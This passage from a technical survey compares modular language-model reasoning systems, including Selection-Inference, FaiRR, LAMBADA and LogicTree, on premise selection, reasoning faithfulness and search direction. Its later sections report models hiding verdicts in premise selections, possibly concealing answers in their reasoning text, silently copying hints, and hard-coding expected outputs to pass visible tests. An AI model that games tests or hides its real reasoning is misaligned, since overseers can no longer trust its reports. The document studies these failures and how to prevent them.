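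Scoring is slow because the model must process the whole theory again for every premise. A fine-tuned model can output sentence labels instead, as ProofWriter does. For round 1 it might write "sent 4. We know that sent 1.", where the labels stand for R1 and F1. In Creswell and Shanahan's version, a program extracts the labels, discards the rest of the output, and substitutes the original sentences. The inference module then receives "Kind people are young. We know that Anne is kind." FaiRR's classifiers likewise can only select existing sentences.

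All three methods guarantee that a trace is connected. They don't guarantee that a selection is any good, as a small evaluation by hand shows. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2023), in the conference version of the paper, had two of its authors rate 50 problems from each of five bAbI tasks. bAbI is a set of toy questions about, for example, people carrying objects between rooms. The figures are percentages:

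| Task | Premises really in the text: chain of thought / SI | Valid selection: chain of thought / SI | Correct inference: chain of thought / SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 82 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 52 / 96 |
| Two supporting facts | 68 / 100 | 12 / 24 | 16 / 24 |
| Three supporting facts | 6 / 100 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 2 |
| Deduction | 62 / 100 | 68 / 100 | 68 / 100 |
| Induction | 42 / 100 | 52 / 62 | 52 / 58 |

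SI scores 100% in the first comparison by construction. On questions with three supporting facts, every premise it selected was real, but only 12% of its selections were valid and 2% of its inferences were correct.

### The 2022 results

The main experiment covered ten tasks: the five from bAbI and ProofWriter problems of depth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The models came from DeepMind's Gopher family and had 7 billion or 280 billion parameters. All of them received five examples in the prompt. The chain-of-thought prompts used the same worked examples as SI, with selection and inference run together, so that comparison tests the split itself. These are the average percentages of correct answers in the 2023 version:

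| Model | Unaided | Chain of thought | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.94 | 41.32 | 58.75 |
| 280 billion | 33.84 | 44.03 | not tested |

With SI, the small model beat one 40 times its size. This was a striking result for 2022, but the scoring exaggerates the gap in several ways.

The small model's unaided score of 2.94% mostly reflects how it phrased its answers, because an answer counted only if it matched the expected text. When it could choose from a list of answers, it scored 59.21%, slightly more than SI. Guessing is much easier with a list, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 2.94% clearly understates the model's ability.

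Creswell and colleagues also chose when SI stopped on ProofWriter, running it for exactly as many rounds as the proof needed (one round for depth 0). A real user would not know that number in advance. Extra rounds can improve accuracy by giving SI time to recover, but they helped little at depth 2 because the model kept making similar selections.

The researchers removed all the "unknown" problems from ProofWriter, and SI answered "true" if one of its inferences matched the goal and "false" otherwise. A system that derived nothing useful would therefore have been right about every false goal. If true and false goals were equally common, as they are in the full dataset, it would have scored about 50%. SI with prompting scored 57.93%, which is not much better. Chain of thought did not default to "false" and scored 15.73% with the small model. SI's lead over the baselines also shrank as the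 proofs got deeper.

Its clearest success was on bAbI's deduction task, where it answered every question correctly after seeing five examples. A typical problem can be solved with one good selection of premises. For example, the model is given that Emily is a cat and that cats are afraid of wolves, and must answer what Emily is afraid of.

Creswell and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model to select and another to infer, using single steps from ProofWriter's proofs. This raised accuracy from 57.93% to 78.95%. The traces were also closer to the reference proofs than those of the same model trained to write a whole proof at once. The model trained on whole proofs found most of the right steps but often put them in the wrong order, repeated some and added unnecessary ones.

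### Why inference is easy to learn and selection is hard

The selection module needed much more training than the inference module. Both trained on batches of 16 examples. The inference module passed 99% accuracy after 300 steps, or about 4,800 examples. The selection module trained for 40,000 steps, or about 640,000 examples, which took 50 hours. Its selections then matched the reference more than 80% of the time at most depths, but less often on problems that needed more steps.

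Inference was easy partly because the selection contains everything the module needs. Given "Kind people are young. We know that Anne is kind.", the module has to copy a name from one sentence and a property from the other, which pretrained models could already do fairly well. The depth of the problem makes no difference because the module receives only the selection.

Selection depends on the whole theory and on the goal. R1 and F1 are a good first choice for "Anne is quiet" because R3 leads to the goal, R3 requires Anne to be young, and R1 can establish that she is young. The module has to work this out before it makes its first selection. In a problem of depth 5, that selection has to lead toward a goal five steps away, so the module must more or less find the proof before it can begin. Creswell and colleagues describe this as a need for planning and leave it as an open problem. The last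 selection is much easier because the theory by then contains every intermediate conclusion.

One failed SI trace shows the selection module working without a plan. The goal was to determine whether the lion visits the mouse. SI correctly derived that the lion chases the mouse, and from this that the lion is green. The theory also included the rule that anything green visits the mouse, so one more step would have finished the proof. Instead, the module repeated its previous selection, and SI derived again that the lion is green and ran out of rounds.

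Planning also explains much of the difference between FaiRR and iterative ProofWriter on deep problems. Iterative ProofWriter doesn't plan because it derives everything it can, so order doesn't matter. FaiRR's rule selector has to predict which rules are needed to prove the goal and whether any steps are still missing, and it makes mistakes more often as proofs grow longer. Giving the goal to the selection module avoids many irrelevant steps but makes selection harder.

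The selection figures are probably somewhat too low, because a selection counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. If the reference were R1 and F1, the equally good choice of R2 and F2 would count as an error.

The 99% figure for inference also overstates how well the module works in use, but for a different reason. The module was trained and tested on well-chosen selections, while in use it also receives bad ones. In one published trace, the selection contains the rule "If Erin is smart and Erin is rough then Erin is white" and the facts that Erin is green and that Erin is rough. It doesn't include the fact that Erin is smart, but the module still concludes that she is white. This happens to be true, because the theory also contains a rule that rough things are white, and the trace reaches the right answer. The trace is connected but not valid, and checking its final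 answer or confirming that all its premises are real would not reveal the error.

Template sentences also make inference easier. On EntailmentBank's science questions, however, the module received the facts that the sun is a star and that a planet's orbit around its star takes one planetary year. It wrongly inferred that a complete revolution of the sun around the earth takes one solar year.

Newer models still select premises unevenly. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini to pick the smallest set of premises that proves a goal. The theories were syllogisms ("All a are b", "No b are c") with invented words. Models trained on short inferences generalized to longer ones to some extent, but models trained only on complex inferences did substantially worse on the simple inferences that make them up.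 A selector for a step-by-step prover should therefore train on short problems as well as long ones, because the problem that remains near the end of a long proof is short.

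## Restricting what each module can see

Suppose the selection module is given the goal "Anne is quiet" and chooses poorly, picking R4 (kind people are green) and F1 (Anne is kind). These imply only that Anne is green. But a model that can also read the goal may write "Anne is quiet" anyway and cite R4 and F1 as support. Creswell and Shanahan often saw this with EntailmentWriter, Dalvi and colleagues' model for EntailmentBank, which reads the goal and the theory and writes a whole proof in one output. On ProofWriter problems, its last inference tended to help with the answer without following from the premises it had just selected.

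SI and FaiRR prevent this by never giving the goal to the inference module. A module that receives only R4 and F1 has no information that "quiet" is the target word. This is usually called faithfulness by construction, because the conclusion has to come from the selected premises, which are the module's only input, however well it was trained. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) used the phrase earlier for text classifiers in which one model selects part of a document and a second model classifies the document from that part alone.

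Hiding the rest of the theory from the inference module also prevents it from using premises it doesn't cite. A module that can read all eight premises might derive "Anne is young" from R2 and F2 while citing R1 and F1. The conclusion would be true and the cited step valid, but the proof would not record how the model reached that conclusion.

A model can reason much worse when it sees the answer it is supposed to reach. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in mathematics by having one model write solutions to the same problems with and without the right answer in its prompt. The experimenters kept only the solutions that reached the right answer and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. On the MATH-500 test set, the copy trained on solutions written without seeing the answer scored 95.1%, while the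 copy trained on solutions written with the answer in view scored 78.9%. Since both sets contained only right answers, the difference must lie in the reasoning.

### Which inputs reach which stage

In the table, "theory" includes any statements the system has already inferred. When one model writes everything in a single output, each stage also has access to what the model has written so far.

| System | Selection reads | Inference reads | Answer comes from |
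|---|---|---|---|
| SI | goal, theory | selected premises only | last inference and the answer options |
| FaiRR | goal, theory | selected premises only | a program that looks for the goal among the inferences |
| ProofWriter, iterative | theory | theory | a program that looks for the goal among the inferences |
| ProofWriter, single-shot | goal, theory | goal, theory | goal, theory |
| EntailmentWriter | goal, theory | goal, theory | goal, theory |
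| Chain of thought | goal, theory | goal, theory | goal, theory |

FaiRR also restricts selection slightly, because its fact selector reads the chosen rule but none of the others. Iterative ProofWriter has no goal to leak, but the second leak is still possible because the model reads the whole theory at every step.

The SI row describes Creswell and Shanahan's version, in which a module called the halter decides when to stop and answers by picking the option that most closely matches the last inference. On ProofWriter the halter must also see the goal, because the answers "true" and "false" refer to it. The goal alone reveals little about the answer, since the dataset pairs every goal with its negation and a model that read only the goal would be right half the time.

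Two sentences of ordinary English often support several conclusions, and hiding the goal makes it harder to tell which one is useful. The modular prover NLProofS instead shows the goal to the model that writes its steps.

### Taking the premises away

If a system computes its answer from its trace, removing or replacing the premises it needs should make its answers less accurate. Creswell and Shanahan tested this by giving models unrelated premises on EntailmentBank and no facts on ProofWriter. The ProofWriter theories kept the rules that the proof needed, but without facts no valid proof remained. They tested SI, a version of EntailmentWriter that gives an answer after its proof, and a model they trained to write a proof and then an answer. The last model did poorly, since it still got many answers right in both tests.

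| System | EntailmentBank, unrelated premises | Drop in points | ProofWriter, no facts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 9.4% | 63.0 | 29.5% | 48.8 |
| Proof, then answer | 30.0% | 34.6 | 61.2% | 4.3 |
| EntailmentWriter | 23.0% | 27.0 | 53.4% | 0.1 |

SI depends on its premises far more than the two baselines do, but the table overstates the difference. The published EntailmentBank examples have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%, close to what both baselines scored. SI scored well below that because only SI could answer "unknown", which explains part of the gap.

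The ProofWriter baselines' accuracy had little room to fall, because it was low even with every fact in place. EntailmentWriter scored 53.5% on questions with two possible answers, barely above chance, and the other baseline scored about 65%. EntailmentWriter's drop of 0.1 points shows that it had never learned to solve these problems, but is weak evidence about whether a competent single-shot model would ignore the facts.

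Creswell and Shanahan report that SI answered "unknown" in 69.7% of these cases, which was the right response because no valid proof existed. In the other 30.3% it gave a verdict, and nearly all of those verdicts were correct (29.5% of all cases), so it can't have been guessing. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the model trained on proof and answer looks for a rule that ends in the goal's predicate, and SI may well have used the same cue. If the only rules left are the ones the proof needs, one of them ends in "quiet" or "not quiet", which reveals the verdict. The selector can pick that rule, the inference module can repeat its ending, and the halter can match it to the goal.

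Such an answer still comes from the trace, so the trace is faithful but not valid. A reader can catch this error, unlike a hidden shortcut, because the trace cites no fact about Anne.

### Which restriction does the work

Creswell and Shanahan also ran a hybrid that separates two of the restrictions. One model wrote the entire proof with the goal in view, and the halter then answered from the proof's last line. This hybrid scored 79.9% on ProofWriter, against 65.4% for the model that wrote its own answer and 78.3% for SI without search. The gain in accuracy came from restricting what the answer was based on. Hiding the goal from the inference module did not add to that gain, at least without search, so it has to be justified by the quality of the traces.

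On that score the most quoted result concerns invented premises. These are the percentages of EntailmentBank problems in which each system made some up:

| System | Only the needed premises supplied | Distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 1 | 0 |
| EntailmentWriter | 3 | 0 |
| Proof, then answer | 10 | 60 |
| Whole proof, answer by the halter | 15 | 23 |

The 60% is a poor standard of comparison because it comes from a model that answered only 7.8% of those questions correctly, far worse than guessing. The hybrid's 23% is a fairer one, though adding search raised it to 40%. EntailmentWriter saw the goal throughout but invented almost no premises, because it refers to them by label, as SI does. Labels therefore prevent invention, even in a single-shot system. Invented premises were rare on ProofWriter, where the sentences follow a few templates. The hybrid invented them in 4% of one-step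 problems, and every other figure was 0 or 1%.

On ProofWriter, the two baselines' traces matched the reference proofs' intermediate conclusions better than SI's did, but matched their premises worse. The baselines wrote the right conclusions without the premises that lead to them, as one would expect if they did not derive those conclusions from the premises they stated.

### Changing the names and the attributes

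Deleting premises tests whether a system needs them. Sanyal and colleagues instead kept the logic of each problem and changed its vocabulary. They trained FaiRR and iterative ProofWriter on problems up to depth 3, then replaced the names in the test theories (Charlie might become Paul), the attributes (blue might become soft), or both, with words absent from training. Each theory had five altered versions. These are the percentages of correct proofs:

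| Test theories | ProofWriter, iterative | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| New names | 88.4 | 95.9 |
| New attributes | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| Both new | 93.4 | 94.3 |

On problems with new names, ProofWriter's proof accuracy at depth 3 fell from 99.1% to 67.8%, while FaiRR's fell from 95.3% to 85.7%. Names should not affect a proof, so ProofWriter had evidently learned something about the particular names in its training data. Sanyal and colleagues argue that FaiRR has less opportunity to do this because each of its modules reads less.

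The results for new attributes don't fit this explanation. FaiRR did slightly worse than ProofWriter overall, and clearly worse at depth 3 (84.1% against 92.1%). Oddly, ProofWriter did better when both names and attributes were new than when only the names were. The paper does not explain why restricting inputs helped with new names but not with new attributes.

Because FaiRR's modules are separate, the researchers could retrain them one at a time on altered theories. Retraining the knowledge composer on new names raised proof accuracy from 95.9% to 97.6%, while retraining the rule selector gave 96.7% and the fact selector 95.8%. The composer reads only one rule and a few facts, but retraining it helped most, so a module can be sensitive to vocabulary even when its input is short.

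Sanyal and colleagues also tested whether ProofWriter uses only the premises it cites. They took theories on which it had made errors, deleted everything irrelevant by hand, and put the sentences back one by one. ProofWriter correctly inferred that Chris is quiet when given only "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue". When they added "Steve is blue", it inferred that Dave is quiet and cited the same two sentences. The theory doesn't mention Dave, so the name was probably left over from training.

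The added sentence was irrelevant to the cited step but still changed its conclusion, so the conclusion cannot have come from the cited premises alone. FaiRR's composer could not fail this way because it would never receive the sentence about Steve. The handful of cases here were all picked from ProofWriter's failures, so they show that uncited sentences can affect its conclusions, but not how often this happens.

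### What the design guarantees

Selecting by label or by classifier guarantees that the trace is connected, except when the output is malformed. Malformed outputs probably explain SI's 1% of invented premises, and a program could filter them out. Separating the modules guarantees that the goal can influence an inference only through the selection.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a way to see how far this goes. They set three conditions for saying that an answer rests on the reasoning written before it:

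- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer.
- *Completeness*: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds nothing further about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where P is the prompt, C the chain of reasoning and A the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

If C is the selection and A is the inference in a single step of SI, completeness holds exactly because the inference module never receives the prompt. The other two conditions depend on the models, since a selection may contain too little to determine any conclusion, and an inference module could write the same sentence whatever selection it received.

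The design also does not ensure that a selection is sensible or that a step is correct. When Creswell and Shanahan gave their inference module the reference selections, it was right at least 99.9% of the time on ProofWriter, but only 64% of its inferences on EntailmentBank passed an automatic similarity measure. Some of those that failed may have been sound conclusions worded differently.

Restricting each module's input produces a record that makes errors easier to find and repair. Creswell and colleagues point out that a person can replace a wrong inference and rerun the steps after it, which works only if those steps really depend on it. Language models also find errors in mathematical solutions more reliably when they check each step against only its own premises, according to *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025).

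### The selector can still steer

The selector reads the goal and the whole theory, so it could decide the verdict itself and encode it in its selection. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a selector picks the first word of a text if its own verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The second model can then recover the verdict by counting the words. Its answer depends entirely on the selection, even though the selected words don't explain the verdict.

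*This Reads Like That* (2023) recounts that Jacovi and Goldberg called such selections "Trojan explanations" and blamed them on training both modules together on the final answer. SI and FaiRR instead train each module separately on single steps from reference proofs, so the selector isn't rewarded for encoding a hidden signal and the inference module doesn't learn to decode one. Separate training is a good safeguard against such codes, but a weaker one against a selector that picks real premises that lead an error-prone inference module toward the goal. SI's correct verdicts on theories without facts look like examples of this.

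A system that does train on final answers has more to worry about. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had a model read a question and write out its reasoning, then predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The reward was higher the more probable the reasoning made the right answer. A matched version could still see the question when answering. These are the percentages of correct answers:

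| Test set | Answers from the reasoning alone | Also sees the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.5 | 68.7 |

Hiding the question reduced performance only slightly on three of the five datasets but considerably on MMLU. The answers also depended more on the reasoning. Deleting or garbling parts of the reasoning lowered the probability of the right answer more in the restricted version than in the unrestricted one.

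Viteri and colleagues consider whether the model could work out the answer privately and hide it in the text. They reply that training penalized text unlike the original model's, and that the reasoning also helped other models to answer, including GPT-2, which is too weak to decode an elaborate cipher. This rules out ciphers, but the model could still guess an answer and state it in plain English, which would also help GPT-2. Their better argument is that a model cannot solve a hard problem just while reading it, so it has to use the text to think. This argument is weaker for easy questions.

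### Background knowledge stays in the weights

The inference module retains what it learned in pretraining even when the goal is hidden. Given the premise that a mirror is a reflective object, it can add that mirrors reflect light, even if that isn't in the selected premises. The risk is small in made-up worlds, since pretraining doesn't teach the module whether a fictional Anne is quiet. With real subjects, the module may supply missing premises without any sign in the trace, or contradict the ones it has. Creswell and colleagues wondered, but did not test, whether their largest model did worse than the small one on multiple-choice questions because it relied on expectations such as sheep being afraid of wolves, even when the text said otherwise.

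Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions test this more directly. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports an accuracy of 91.2% and a content effect of 5.2 for a modular system, compared with 83.4% and 14.9 for a language model that did the whole task in one step. A content effect of zero would mean that believability made no difference. The modular system also translates the sentences into formal logic, so the two systems differ in more than what each module reads. Some content effect remains because a language model still does the translating.

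### When the last step sees the question

A system that restricts every intermediate step can still lose the benefit if its answering module reads the original question and guesses. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much protection the intermediate steps give on their own by comparing three ways of prompting the same model on 1,200 questions. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model broke the question into subquestions and answered them all in one context. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that did not include the original question. The last two use the same format, so comparing them isolates the effect of separate contexts.

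| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a misleading cue (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| Sensitivity of the answer to errors inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

Splitting the question made the answer depend more on the reasoning but gave no protection against misleading cues, such as a user who suggests a wrong answer. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts prevented most of the cues' influence but lowered accuracy by about four points. The final step still received the question and could have ignored the subanswers, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge. It seldom followed the misleading cue, though, perhaps because the subanswers were free of it. SI's halter is restricted further. It chooses among the options without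 access to the question, so it cannot repair a bad last inference.

### Restricting only during training

Separate calls are awkward for a model that reasons in one long output. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that such models often settle on an answer before their text reaches it. Jia and colleagues looked for a substitute for separate calls that is used only in training. They added hints to arithmetic problems ("A Stanford professor guessed", followed by a number). The hints were correct three times out of four. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a small model learned to copy the hint and rarely mentioned it.

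One of their remedies blocks the answer's access to the prompt during training updates, so that what the model learns has to pass through the written reasoning. The model still has access to the full text when it is used. Another remedy lets only the written reasoning contribute directly to the updates. Both made the model mention the hint much more often.

Neither remedy reliably stopped the shortcuts. On a programming task, models still passed the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, but with either remedy they disclosed this in their reasoning far more often. In a larger test, Jia and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints afterward. With the second remedy, the model was as likely to follow the wrong hints as it was with ordinary training. However, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 90% of the cases where it followed one,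 while under ordinary training such mentions became rarer over time.

### Restricting what a model may write

A module can also bypass the reasoning through what it adds to the theory. If a language model reads a contract and writes down the facts for a logic program, it may include the desired conclusion as a fact, which the program will then prove without applying any rule. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by barring the model from proposing any fact whose predicate appears as the conclusion of a rule. A statement with such a predicate can then enter the theory only if the program derives it, so its proof must contain at least one rule application, whatever the model writes.

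In the running example, the model could write "Anne is rough" but not "Anne is young" or "Anne is quiet". It also could not write "Anne is kind", even though F1 states it, because R5 concludes that blue people are kind. The limit suits theories in which the given facts and the derived conclusions use different words. Many legal rules are like that, but RuleTaker-style theories need not be.

The limit also doesn't stop the model from stating false facts in the permitted vocabulary, so Li and colleagues added two checks. The model reads the source twice, and the system answers only if both readings lead to the same verdict. On some tasks, a model then rechecks each contributing fact against the source. On 240 legal questions, the logic program alone got 98.8% right. With restricted vocabulary and double reading, the system answered 233 questions, all correctly, and abstained on the other seven.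 Its score was 97.1% with abstentions counted as errors, and the difference between the two scores is within the range of chance. In those runs, the model was only instructed to respect the vocabulary. The researchers later tested an enforced limit by replaying the recorded outputs with forbidden conclusions added.

Li and colleagues measured what the recheck contributed on questions about contracts, keeping both readings fixed. With a DeepSeek model, the recheck withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had survived the double reading, along with 51 right ones. With a model called Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 right ones. Ignoring the cost of the extra calls, the recheck is worth having with the DeepSeek model if a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an abstention, and with Seed if it is more than 2.75 times as bad.

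## Choosing a search direction and a stopping rule

Forward and backward chaining can find the same proof of "Anne is quiet", but they do different work on the way. Forward chaining that runs until nothing new follows applies rules six times:

```
R1 with F1                       Anne is young
R2 with F2                       Anne is young (again)
R2 with F3                       Bob is young
R4 with F1                       Anne is green
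R3 with "Anne is young" and F2   Anne is quiet
R3 with "Bob is young" and F3    Bob is quiet
```

The proof needs only two of the five new statements. Backward chaining visits four goals:

```
Anne is quiet          no fact, so try R3
├─ Anne is young       no fact, so try R1
│  └─ Anne is kind     F1
└─ Anne is rough       F2
```

All four belong to proof A. Backward chaining can still waste effort on relevant subgoals that have no proof, whereas forward chaining wastes it on true but irrelevant statements. If F1 were missing, the backward search would go from "Anne is kind" through R5 to "Anne is blue", fail to prove it, and return to "Anne is young" to try R2.

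Which direction wastes more work depends on the theory. If the facts trigger hundreds of rules and only a few rules end in "quiet", backward chaining takes less work. If many rules end in "quiet" and the facts satisfy just one of them, forward chaining may take less. Forward chaining also saves work when many goals share a theory, because every goal can be checked against the same list of conclusions. *SPARQL in N3* (2025), a paper on rule languages for web data, treats the two directions as equally expressive and reports a distinct benefit for backward reasoning in large search spaces.

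### Selecting premises together or in turn

A forward step needs a rule and the facts that satisfy it. The theory about Anne and Bob has five rules and three facts, so there are 5 × (3 + 3) = 30 ways to combine one rule with one or two facts. Each inference adds a fact, so the number of combinations grows to 50 after the first inference and 180 once the theory contains all five conclusions. A module that picks the rule first and then goes through the facts makes 5 + 3 = 8 comparisons at the start and 13 at the end.

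*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to argue for backward chaining. A backward search compares the goal with each rule's conclusion, and the chosen rule determines the subgoals. SI avoids considering every combination of premises by picking them one at a time, but Kazemi and colleagues point out that it can't repair a bad first choice.

FaiRR also picks a rule and then its facts, but it chains forward. A forward system can therefore avoid the problem too, so the count of 30 is an argument against selecting all premises together rather than against forward chaining.

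### How LAMBADA works

In LAMBADA, an ordinary program runs a backward search and calls a language model for four jobs. The model gets a few examples in each prompt and has no special training.

| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check | the goal and all facts | proved, disproved or unknown |
| Rule selection | the goal and all rules | the rules whose conclusions match the goal |
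| Goal decomposition | the goal and one rule | the subgoals that the rule requires |
| Sign agreement | the goal and one rule | whether both are positive or both negative |

The fact check module first picks the most relevant fact and then judges whether it settles the goal. If it doesn't, the module sets that fact aside and tries once more. Rule selection also uses two calls: one lists the conclusion of every rule and need only run once per theory, and the other compares those conclusions with the current goal.

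The program combines the modules by calling itself on each subgoal:

```
prove(goal, depth):
    verdict = fact_check(goal)
    if verdict is proved or disproved: return verdict
    if depth is 0: return unknown
    for each rule from rule_selection(goal), shortest first:
        subgoals = goal_decomposition(rule, goal)
        if prove(g, depth − 1) is proved for every subgoal g:
            if sign_agreement(rule, goal): return proved
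            otherwise: return disproved
    return unknown
```

Starting with a depth limit of 2, the search goes from "Anne is quiet" to "Anne is young" with a limit of 1, then to "Anne is kind" with a limit of 0, where a fact proves it. With a starting limit of 1, the search would give up on "Anne is young" before trying any rule and return "unknown". The goal "Anne is not quiet" leads to the same search. R3 succeeds again, but its conclusion is positive and the goal is negative, so the verdict is "disproved".

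A cache avoids repeated work, since a subgoal proved at one depth limit stays proved at any higher limit, and one that was unknown at a given limit is unknown at any lower limit. The program also abandons a branch that returns to a goal it is already trying to prove. If the theory also included a rule that kind people are blue, then to prove that Bob is kind, the search would need to show that he is blue, which would require showing that he is kind. The depth limit would eventually end such a loop, so this check mainly saves calls. It recognizes only exact repeats, and in one published trace the search continued through a subgoal that was the negation of the original goal.

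### The 2022 results

Kazemi and colleagues compared LAMBADA with SI and chain of thought, using Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model for all three. The table shows LAMBADA's relative gains in label accuracy over the other two methods, so a rise from 50% to 75% would count as a 50% gain.

| Test problems | Gain over chain of thought | Gain over SI |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter with "unknown" goals, depth 5 | 44% | 56% |
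| PrOntoQA, depth 5 | 37% | 113% |
| ParaRules | 43% | not tested |

Chain of thought did much better on ProofWriter when Kazemi and colleagues left out the "unknown" goals. They note that chain of thought has no natural way to write out a reason for "unknown". Leaving those goals out also made guessing easier, because most of the remaining goals containing "not" were false and most of the others were true. The researchers checked chain of thought's proofs for 50 depth-5 problems where its verdict was right, and only 28% of the proofs were correct. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct in a similar check.

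Kazemi and colleagues also examined why SI failed. On provable PrOntoQA problems that SI got wrong, its later inferences were less likely than its earlier ones to belong to the reference proof. They attribute this to the growing theory. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because five rounds add only a handful of sentences and an early bad selection could also mislead later ones.

Repetition was a clearer problem. On the depth-5 ProofWriter problems where SI missed an existing proof, only 29% of its traces had five different inferences, and in 7% all five were the same. SI had just five rounds, so a single repeat ruled out any proof that needed five steps.

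When the researchers tested each LAMBADA module separately on about 100 examples, rule selection did worst, followed by goal decomposition. Rule selection had to find *every* matching rule to count as correct, so some of its errors would not have prevented a proof. Sign agreement was nearly perfect, and fact check was right 94% of the time with one attempt at finding the fact and nearly always with two. With a 62-billion-parameter model, rule selection and fact check became much worse, while the other two modules still did well. Both modules that got worse have to search a list, and selection was the hard part for SI too.

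Prompting a model to write an ordinary chain of thought that starts from the goal takes much less computation. Kazemi and colleagues tried this and got label accuracy similar to that of a forward chain of thought, but substantially worse proofs. One likely reason is that a chain of thought has to choose the right rule at each step, whereas LAMBADA can go back and try another.

### LogicTree and the case for going forward

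He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, kept LAMBADA's tree search but reversed its direction. Their system also prompts a language model for four jobs:

- *Forward selection* takes one fact and picks every rule that it satisfies at least in part.
- *Derivation* applies one rule to the available facts or reports that a condition is missing.
- *Backward selection* identifies the missing facts and looks for them in a store of given and derived facts.
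- *Verification* compares each new statement with the goal.

For "Anne is quiet", a search that starts from F2 might go like this:

```
Anne is rough
├─ R3: needs "Anne is young", not in the store → dead end
└─ R2: Anne is young → add to the store
   └─ R3: needs "Anne is rough", in the store → Anne is quiet
```

R3 fails at first only because the system has not yet derived that Anne is young. Once it derives this with R2, it tries R3 again, and backward selection finds the other fact R3 needs. The backward selection module only looks up facts that the system already has. It never turns a missing fact into a new subgoal, so despite its name it does no backward chaining.

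All branches share the store, so a fact derived in one can supply a missing premise for a rule in another. LogicTree also records how it derived each fact. When it reaches the goal, it traces these records back to assemble a proof without the dead ends.

A simple program orders the search by comparing words. It starts with facts about the goal's subject and, of the selected rules, first tries those that share words with the goal. On ProofWriter with GPT-4o, this ordering cut the average search from 47.0 steps to 23.5 and raised proof accuracy from 91.7% to 97.0%. Asking a language model to choose the order helped less.

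He and Roy tested several systems on 1,790 problems from five datasets. They checked the proofs by hand and accepted any proof in which every step was valid. The table gives the averages with GPT-4o. One of the systems, tree of thoughts, has a model propose several next steps and explores them as branches.

| System | Direction | Proof accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogicTree | forward | 95.6 |
| Tree of thoughts | forward | 83.1 |
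| LAMBADA | backward | 81.6 |
| Chain of thought | forward | 72.0 |
| SI | forward | 70.4 |

LogicTree also beat the two reasoning-trained models in the study, o1-mini and o3-mini.

He and Roy then examined individual steps on 100 ProofWriter problems. LAMBADA selected premises more accurately than tree of thoughts, as expected from the argument about combinations, but tree of thoughts drew correct inferences more often. He and Roy suggest this is because most of the text language models are trained on goes from premises to conclusions. This is plausible, though the two systems' steps aren't quite the same task, since LAMBADA breaks goals down while tree of thoughts derives new facts.

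LAMBADA also took more steps on average (21.5) than LogicTree (20.3) or tree of thoughts (15.7), counting each model call as one step. It took more steps than both on ParaRules and RobustLR, but fewer than both on the other three datasets.

He and Roy's explanations for the extra steps are only partly convincing. They are right that a backward search has to consider rules for the goal and rules for its negation. They also argue that if a rule has two conditions, with m rules that could prove one and n that could prove the other, a backward search faces m × n paths. There are m × n possible combinations, but LAMBADA proves one condition at a time and moves on after the first success, so it tries at most m + n rules at that level. Finally, they argue that a failed backward branch leaves nothing to reuse, whereas a forward search can immediately use every fact it derives. But Kazemi and colleagues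 describe LAMBADA's cache as keeping any subgoal that the search has proved, even if the rest of the branch fails.

### Separating direction from the rest of the design

None of these comparisons changes only the direction:

| System | Direction | Premise selection | After a dead end | Reuse of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | forward | one premise at a time | continues with the same theory | adds inferences to the theory |
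| FaiRR | forward | rule, then facts | continues with the same theory | adds inferences to the theory |
| Tree of thoughts | forward | rule and facts together | tries another branch | none between branches |
| LAMBADA | backward | rule, then facts | tries another rule | cache |
| LogicTree | forward | rule, then missing facts | tries another branch | store of facts |

Other design choices seem to matter more than search direction. LAMBADA's advantage over SI may come as much from its ability to try another rule as from its direction. In He and Roy's results, tree of thoughts and LAMBADA search in opposite directions but are only 1.5 points apart, while the two forward tree searches are 12.5 points apart. LAMBADA even beat tree of thoughts on PrOntoQA-OOD, a harder relative of PrOntoQA, by 93.5% to 86.5%. Removing LogicTree's store of derived facts lowered its score by 4.1 to 11.0 points,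 depending on the dataset.

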